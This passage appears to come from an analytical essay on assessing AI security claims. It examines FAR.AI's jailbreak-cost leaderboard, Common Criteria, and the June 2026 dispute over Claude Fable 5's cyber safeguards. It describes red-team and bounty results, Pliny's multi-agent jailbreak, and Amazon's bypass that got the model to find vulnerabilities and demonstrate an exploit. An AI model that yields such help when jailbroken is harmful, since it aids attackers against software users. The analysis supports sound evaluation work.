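| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every domain |

The gap between the two pairs of models is too large for the method to explain. When FAR.AI varied the assumptions behind its cost estimates, the dollar figures changed but the ranking stayed the same. It also screened the two strongest models at a lower reasoning level than the others, which should have made them easier to jailbreak.

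The dollar figures deserve more caution. By average spend, cyber was Grok's cheapest domain, at $24, but by the stricter estimate it was the most expensive of the four domains where the random search succeeded, at $206. A vendor or critic could quote either figure. The bound of $14,200 is the same for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the biological safeguards of the two weaker models, so it can't be used to rank them. It is also a bound on the average cost, based on the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, which allows for up to three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 random attacks. If there were that many, an attacker who tried only 100 would have about a one in four chance of finding one.

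Outside readers can check FAR.AI's announcement only because FAR.AI also published its method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". The technical report supports a weaker claim. A jailbreak counted towards the $58 average if it was universal in a single domain, and neither the random search nor the red-teamer found a universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

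The public report includes the types of technique, the rules for combining them, the thresholds, the scorers' error rates and the results by domain. It also has sample requests and shortened transcripts. It omits operational details of successful jailbreaks, and some charts identify techniques only by number. FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted version before publication and offers it on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. An ordinary buyer can therefore repeat the general procedure with her own versions of the techniques, but she can't rerun the original test.

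FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the leaderboard. It requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably gets dangerous help from the model. Every defence needed is already in use at more than one leading developer, so a model that fails is behind its competitors. The announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and a model that passes may still be insecure.

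This modesty is justified because the standard excludes adaptive attacks, which cost too much to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static ones stop making progress. So the omission matters most for the two models that got perfect scores. In the interview, Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Five days after the launch, he and Barton-Cooper wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This doesn't contradict the leaderboard's zero, which covers only 1,500 particular attacks.

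Other limits matter less for ranking the four models but would matter to a buyer. FAR.AI checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, not whether they were correct. It tested chat rather than agents, so the results don't cover attacks through planted emails. It left open-weight models out of the first version while it worked out a fair standard, though Gleave says his team has never needed more than a few hours to break one. FAR.AI also tests models before release for many developers, and readers can reasonably ask which ones.

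### Common Criteria certification

Governments faced the same conflict between secrecy and trust before chatbots existed, and addressed it with Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The vendor writes a security target, a document that lists the product's version and configuration, the threats it should resist, the assumptions about its surroundings and the protections the vendor claims it has. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against this document. A certification body, usually a government agency, then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

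The public can normally read the security target, sometimes with confidential details removed, and a summary report. The laboratory sees much more, including design documents, the vendor's test records and, at higher levels of assurance, source code. It also attacks the product. It describes the assumed attacker by scoring the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment an attack would need. These factors are close to the access, knowledge and budget slots of a restated claim.

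This arrangement is a stricter version of the table's second row. The vendor's promises are public, and a qualified outsider has seen the evidence. But the certificate is only as useful as the security target it is based on. Windows 2000 was certified in 2002 against a target based on a profile for well-managed organizations whose users were not hostile. Buyers could tell from the target, but not from the certificate alone, that it didn't address determined attackers on the internet.

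The email vendor could borrow the idea without seeking a formal certificate. It would publish Claim B as its target, give an independent laboratory the 50 emails and a description of the filter, and let the laboratory add its own attacks. Time would be the weak point, because a Common Criteria evaluation often takes many months and applies to one fixed version, while the developer of the underlying model may replace that model several times a year. Laboratories also have decades of experience with smart cards but very little with language models, so two laboratories might attack the same assistant with very different skill.

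### What the law makes public

Legal duties to document security are growing, but many of the documents go to regulators. Kohnfelder and Shostack write that US medical device makers already submit threat models to regulators as part of the approval process, and they want hospitals to see those models too.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to assess cybersecurity risks and include the assessment in their technical documentation. Manufacturers must keep this documentation available for the authorities, but customers have no general right under the Act to read it, so Kohnfelder and Shostack go too far when they say the Act amounts to requiring public threat models. Customers get a shorter set of information with the product, including any known or foreseeable circumstances of use that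 may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. An email assistant sold purely as an online service may fall outside the Act.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The law doesn't require an independent audit or the release of a test set. It covers risks of mass casualties and comparable disasters, so the required disclosures won't show whether a stranger can use a prompt attack to extract a contract from a mailbox.

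A buyer can also use the contract to seek more information. Kohnfelder and Shostack cite Australian guidance that tells operators of industrial equipment to demand a "full and detailed threat model" when they choose a product. The email assistant's buyer could ask for the same, along with permission to test the assistant and report what she finds. If the vendor refuses everything, she can still buy the assistant with its ability to send email switched off, at a price that reflects how little she knows about it.

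## A real claim assessed: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Unlike the invented vendor of the email assistant, which answers whatever the assessor asks, real developers publish some documents, keep others private and argue in public about what they meant. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a strong claim about its resistance to jailbreaks. Three days later, the US government responded to a reported jailbreak with an order that led Anthropic to take the model offline worldwide. Anthropic published enough before and after the order for an outsider to assess the claim.

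### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to vetted partners because it is very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 was meant for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers to stop attackers from using that skill. One program screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activity and sends anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 then answers the blocked request.

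In its launch post, Anthropic reported two results about cyberattacks. It said that an external bug bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", and that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn requests sent by an outside partner, with or without one of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Anthropic immediately qualified the first result. Other outside testers had found no universal jailbreak for long agentic tasks so far, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window". Anthropic added that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

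Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers both models, has the same date. It confirms both results, and its list of later corrections mentions neither, so readers had the details from the start.

The 1,000 hours come from the public part of the bounty, in which contestants attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed to represent "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort", or about 36 seconds per attempt. They found no universal jailbreak, but they found two jailbreaks that each worked on one of the simpler tasks. The private part, against Fable 5 itself, had 2,000 submissions and no successful jailbreak of any kind.

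Anthropic listed several weaknesses of the bounty. Contestants had no direct programming access to the model, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, and the safeguards on Opus 4.8 were not identical to Fable 5's. The launch post mentions none of this, and journalists read it in the obvious way. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported that the company had subjected Fable 5 to over 1,000 hours of external red teaming and also run a bug bounty. The red teaming and the bounty were the same exercise, and the article wrongly attributes most of it to Fable 5.

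### What the other testers found

AISI tested the final launch version of the safeguards. Within a few hours, its red team found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the team had extended the method to agentic work. The model sometimes took several malicious steps in a row, but the team couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI called these results interim and warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

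The unnamed partner that recorded no successes with 30 techniques also tested the final launch version with single-turn requests. The two sets of requests may have differed, but the results were most likely opposite because the partner used public techniques without changing them, while AISI's experts developed an attack for this model. The launch post reports the partner's lack of successes in full, but says only that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Readers of the post alone would not have learned that AISI's experts had already got past the safeguards on single questions.

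Other testers worked mostly on Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Trajectory Labs found a strategy that got the model to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. It had developed the strategy against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It spent roughly five more days on a published method for attacking classifiers and found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware out of the model and failed. ALICE noticed inconsistent blocking of borderline requests but couldn't get the model to complete any of the assigned tasks.

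The most persuasive evidence came from Anthropic's own automated attacker, because it includes a baseline. The attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 trained without the usual refusals, could run the target for up to 400 turns and rewind whenever a classifier blocked it. It completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks, and it built both the attacker and the defence.

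### From launch to redeployment

The first public challenge came around 10 June from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who has a record of jailbreaking AI models. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have got round Fable 5's restrictions by prompting it with several agents. Pliny posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what they said was the model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape its behaviour.

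An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that Pliny had not jailbroken Fable 5's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. In the company's view, Pliny had only got the model to continue after it refused, which works on nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers running. Anthropic also said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

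The more important challenge came from Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. A newsletter article, *Investor and Informant* (2026), says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the Treasury Secretary about the findings on the evening of 11 June. Amazon did not confirm the details when the news site Semafor asked.

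Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the letter, the government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

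On 13 June, David Sacks, a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side on X. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes his account. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to Sacks, the government then issued the order reluctantly and would lift it once Anthropic patched the flaw. Anthropic said publicly that the bypass was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read code and point out flaws, which other public models could also do. It did not think a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model with hundreds of millions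 of users.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier trained specifically to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This is a good fix for a known fault, but it is little evidence of resistance to other techniques. The post doesn't give the number of cases or how much the wording varied. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

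According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also attributes that verdict to the company. Neither account includes CAISI's results, so readers have only a verbal rating.

### The scope list

After the redeployment, Anthropic published a detailed account of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. It sorts cyber activity into four categories by how valuable the activity is to attackers compared with defenders.

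| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
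| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, although some mistaken blocks will occur |

Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row the safety margin. A classifier that blocks only clearly dangerous requests will let some through by mistake, so Anthropic set this one to block many harmless requests too. A jailbreak can then get past the classifier and still reach only something that Anthropic would have preferred to allow. The company calls this a minor jailbreak, and on 30 June it classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. It ranks narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, between minor and universal ones.

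These classifiers do not cover a separate list of activities: fraud and scams without malware, cheating in games, solving captchas, scraping websites, and financial or cryptocurrency crime. Other classifiers block some of these. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is also out of scope, and Anthropic publishes those prompts itself. So the system prompt that Pliny posted would not count against Fable 5's cyber safeguards even if it was genuine.

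Only part of this was public on 9 June. The launch documents distinguished universal jailbreaks from ones that work on a single task, and warned that the safeguards would sometimes block harmless requests. The system card said the blocks covered potentially harmful offensive uses, including dual-use ones, and outlined the test tasks, which were exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and worms, and breaking into a target system. Neither document included the four categories or the list of exclusions, or said that finding a vulnerability would count as less serious if other models could find it too. A careful reader could easily have concluded the opposite, because the launch post cited Mythos-class models' skill at discovering vulnerabilities as a reason for the safeguards, and AISI's statement in the system card listed vulnerability discovery among the offensive subjects on which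 its jailbreak had worked.

Two people applying the later list would probably agree about ransomware or captchas but could still disagree about vulnerabilities, because the boundary between the second and third rows depends on what other models can do that month. They would have to run those models to settle a case.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The same document contains an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic was working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes: capability gain (how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have), breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. These match the four scores in the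 Frontier Model Forum's draft framework.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for instance when a flaw will take a long time to fix, but they may not lower it. This protects outsiders from a developer who wants to argue for a lower level afterward. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, however, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, no matter how broad or public the technique is.

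Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover it that month, when nothing else could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the vulnerability.

That makes sense as a measure of danger, but severity is different from resistance. A jailbreak can become less severe without any repair because rival models improve. The scale also differs from the one Anthropic used at launch. For most of its tests in June, the company sensibly chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards and not to a lack of ability. It counted two bounty entries as successful jailbreaks on tasks from that set. Both might have scored zero for capability gain, since an attacker could have used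 an older model to do the same work. An assessor should therefore ask whether a reported jailbreak count includes every bypass or only those that gave the attacker a new capability.

### Assessing the claim on 9 June and afterwards

The claim's central term, "universal jailbreak", had two definitions on launch day. The launch post defines it as a method that lets someone use the model "as if its safeguards were not present", while the system card defines it as one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. A method that worked on 80% of tasks would meet the second definition but perhaps not the first. Later documents refer to a wide range of harmful behaviours and still give no percentage. Under the system card's definition, the bounty result can be restated as a claim that contestants working inside a coding tool, without direct programming access, will not unlock most cyber tasks on a modified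 Opus 4.8 in about 100,000 attempts. The restated claim is incomplete because the card doesn't specify what the contestants knew about the classifiers.

It was also hard to tell which version of the product the evidence applied to. Anthropic said that some of Pliny's outputs hadn't come from Fable 5. The service sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a user can ask Fable 5 a question and get an answer from Opus 4.8. SecurityWeek doesn't report whether that happened here. Such an answer is relevant to a claim about the service that customers use, but not to a claim about Fable 5 itself. The service also had a new classifier from 1 July, so the launch results no longer described exactly the product on sale.

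On coverage, the launch documents outlined the kinds of harm but did not name the 30 public techniques or give the number of requests the partner tried. Nothing published later supplied the missing details. The scope list describes what the classifiers should block, not what the testers tried.

The system card described the attackers much better. It reported how many hours or days they worked in several cases, which tools they lacked, and how well the automated attacker did against other models. It also included a testable prediction, as Anthropic expected the classifiers to hold up for several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI may already have refuted this, depending on what "hold up" means. Its team got answers to single questions within hours but still couldn't reliably complete a long task after more than two days. The later documents didn't clarify the phrase, but they do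 show that Anthropic worries most about jailbreaks that unlock many dangerous behaviours.

The number of attempts is of little use for assessing universal jailbreaks, which would require the number of serious campaigns, a figure the system card omits. It is more useful for single tasks, where two successes in 100,000 attempts is a rate of 0.002%. If a private submission is comparable to a public attempt, 2,000 submissions at that rate would produce no successes about 96% of the time. Even if Fable 5 had been ten times easier to break than the modified Opus 4.8, they would have produced none about 67% of the time. The lack of successes in the private bounty therefore can't show that Fable 5 was as resistant as the modified Opus 4.8, which received most of the attacks. If the 30 public techniques were a random sample, up to 9.5% of similar techniques could work, at a 95% confidence level.

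The system card accounted for residual risk fairly well. It disclosed known failures, including AISI's, and said that Anthropic did not expect perfect robustness. But readers on 9 June did not have the exclusions, which appeared only after the dispute that made them important. Anthropic's claim had been about universal jailbreaks from the first day, so the company did not invent the distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks to explain away Amazon's result, although the further distinction between harmful and minor jailbreaks was new.

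Anthropic withheld the exact tasks and the attacks, which is reasonable when some of the attacks had worked. It partly made up for this by printing AISI's findings in the institute's own words, including the unfavourable parts. Together, the documents of 9 June supported the conclusion that skilled people could get harmful answers to single questions within hours and complete an occasional task after days of work, but that nobody had yet found a way to unlock everything. Given that conclusion, a narrow jailbreak in the first week would not have been surprising. FAR.AI's later finding that none of its 1,500 attacks was universal against Fable 5 is also consistent with it.

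### Whether the parties disagreed about facts

The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Anthropic confirmed that Amazon's technique had got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and, once, to demonstrate an exploit. Neither the Amazon report nor Pliny's screenshots contradicted the launch claim, because later findings could not change the fact that the bounty had produced no universal jailbreak before 9 June.

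They did disagree about some facts. Sacks said the bypass gave access to the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. Anthropic replied on 30 June that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It had found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Comparing against other models is the right kind of test, and if the results are accurate, what Amazon had shown didn't depend on abilities unique to Mythos. The results don't show how far someone could have taken the technique with more work. AISI had needed only about two days to extend its own jailbreak from single answers to several steps of an attack.

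The published accounts also don't settle whether Amodei refused to fix the flaw. Anthropic's post of 30 June says the company "moved quickly to address the reported bypass" and doesn't mention an earlier request. Both accounts could be true if Amodei declined to withdraw the model over something he considered minor and the company then trained a classifier after the government acted. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion influenced the order, even a perfect account of Fable 5's safeguards might not have prevented it.

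The main disagreement, though, was about what the claim covered. Sacks considered any bypass of the safeguards around a cyberweapon serious in itself. Anthropic judged a bypass by the model's output, and it regarded finding ordinary vulnerabilities as routine defensive work that its classifiers blocked only as a precaution. Pliny's dispute with the company was similar. The system card had defined jailbreaks as deliberate attempts to get round the safeguards, and had expressly included multi-agent methods. The spokesperson added a second condition, that the result must give meaningful help with something dangerous. Anthropic's later term, "minor jailbreak", suits bypasses that fail this second condition better than a flat denial does.

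If the scope list had been public on 9 June, Anthropic could have pointed to the row that classes commonplace vulnerability finding as low-risk. The exploit would have been more difficult for Anthropic, because the list puts exploit development among the high-risk uses that the classifiers should block and makes no exception for exploits that other models can write. Anthropic may not count a short demonstration as an exploit, but its documents don't make that distinction. So the most serious item in Amazon's report could be an in-scope classifier failure and still be rated CJS-0 for severity, and one side could cite the scope list while the other cited the severity rating.

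By September, Anthropic had changed the form of the claim. For the successor model, Claude Fable 5.1, it reported a wider safety margin, fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, and no evidence of "a critical severity jailbreak". This wording addresses the June argument, because a narrow bypass that gives attackers nothing new plainly doesn't contradict it. It also rules out less than the old wording did. If "critical" means CJS-4, the statement would be true of a model with several known jailbreaks at CJS-3, and a buyer should ask how many there are.
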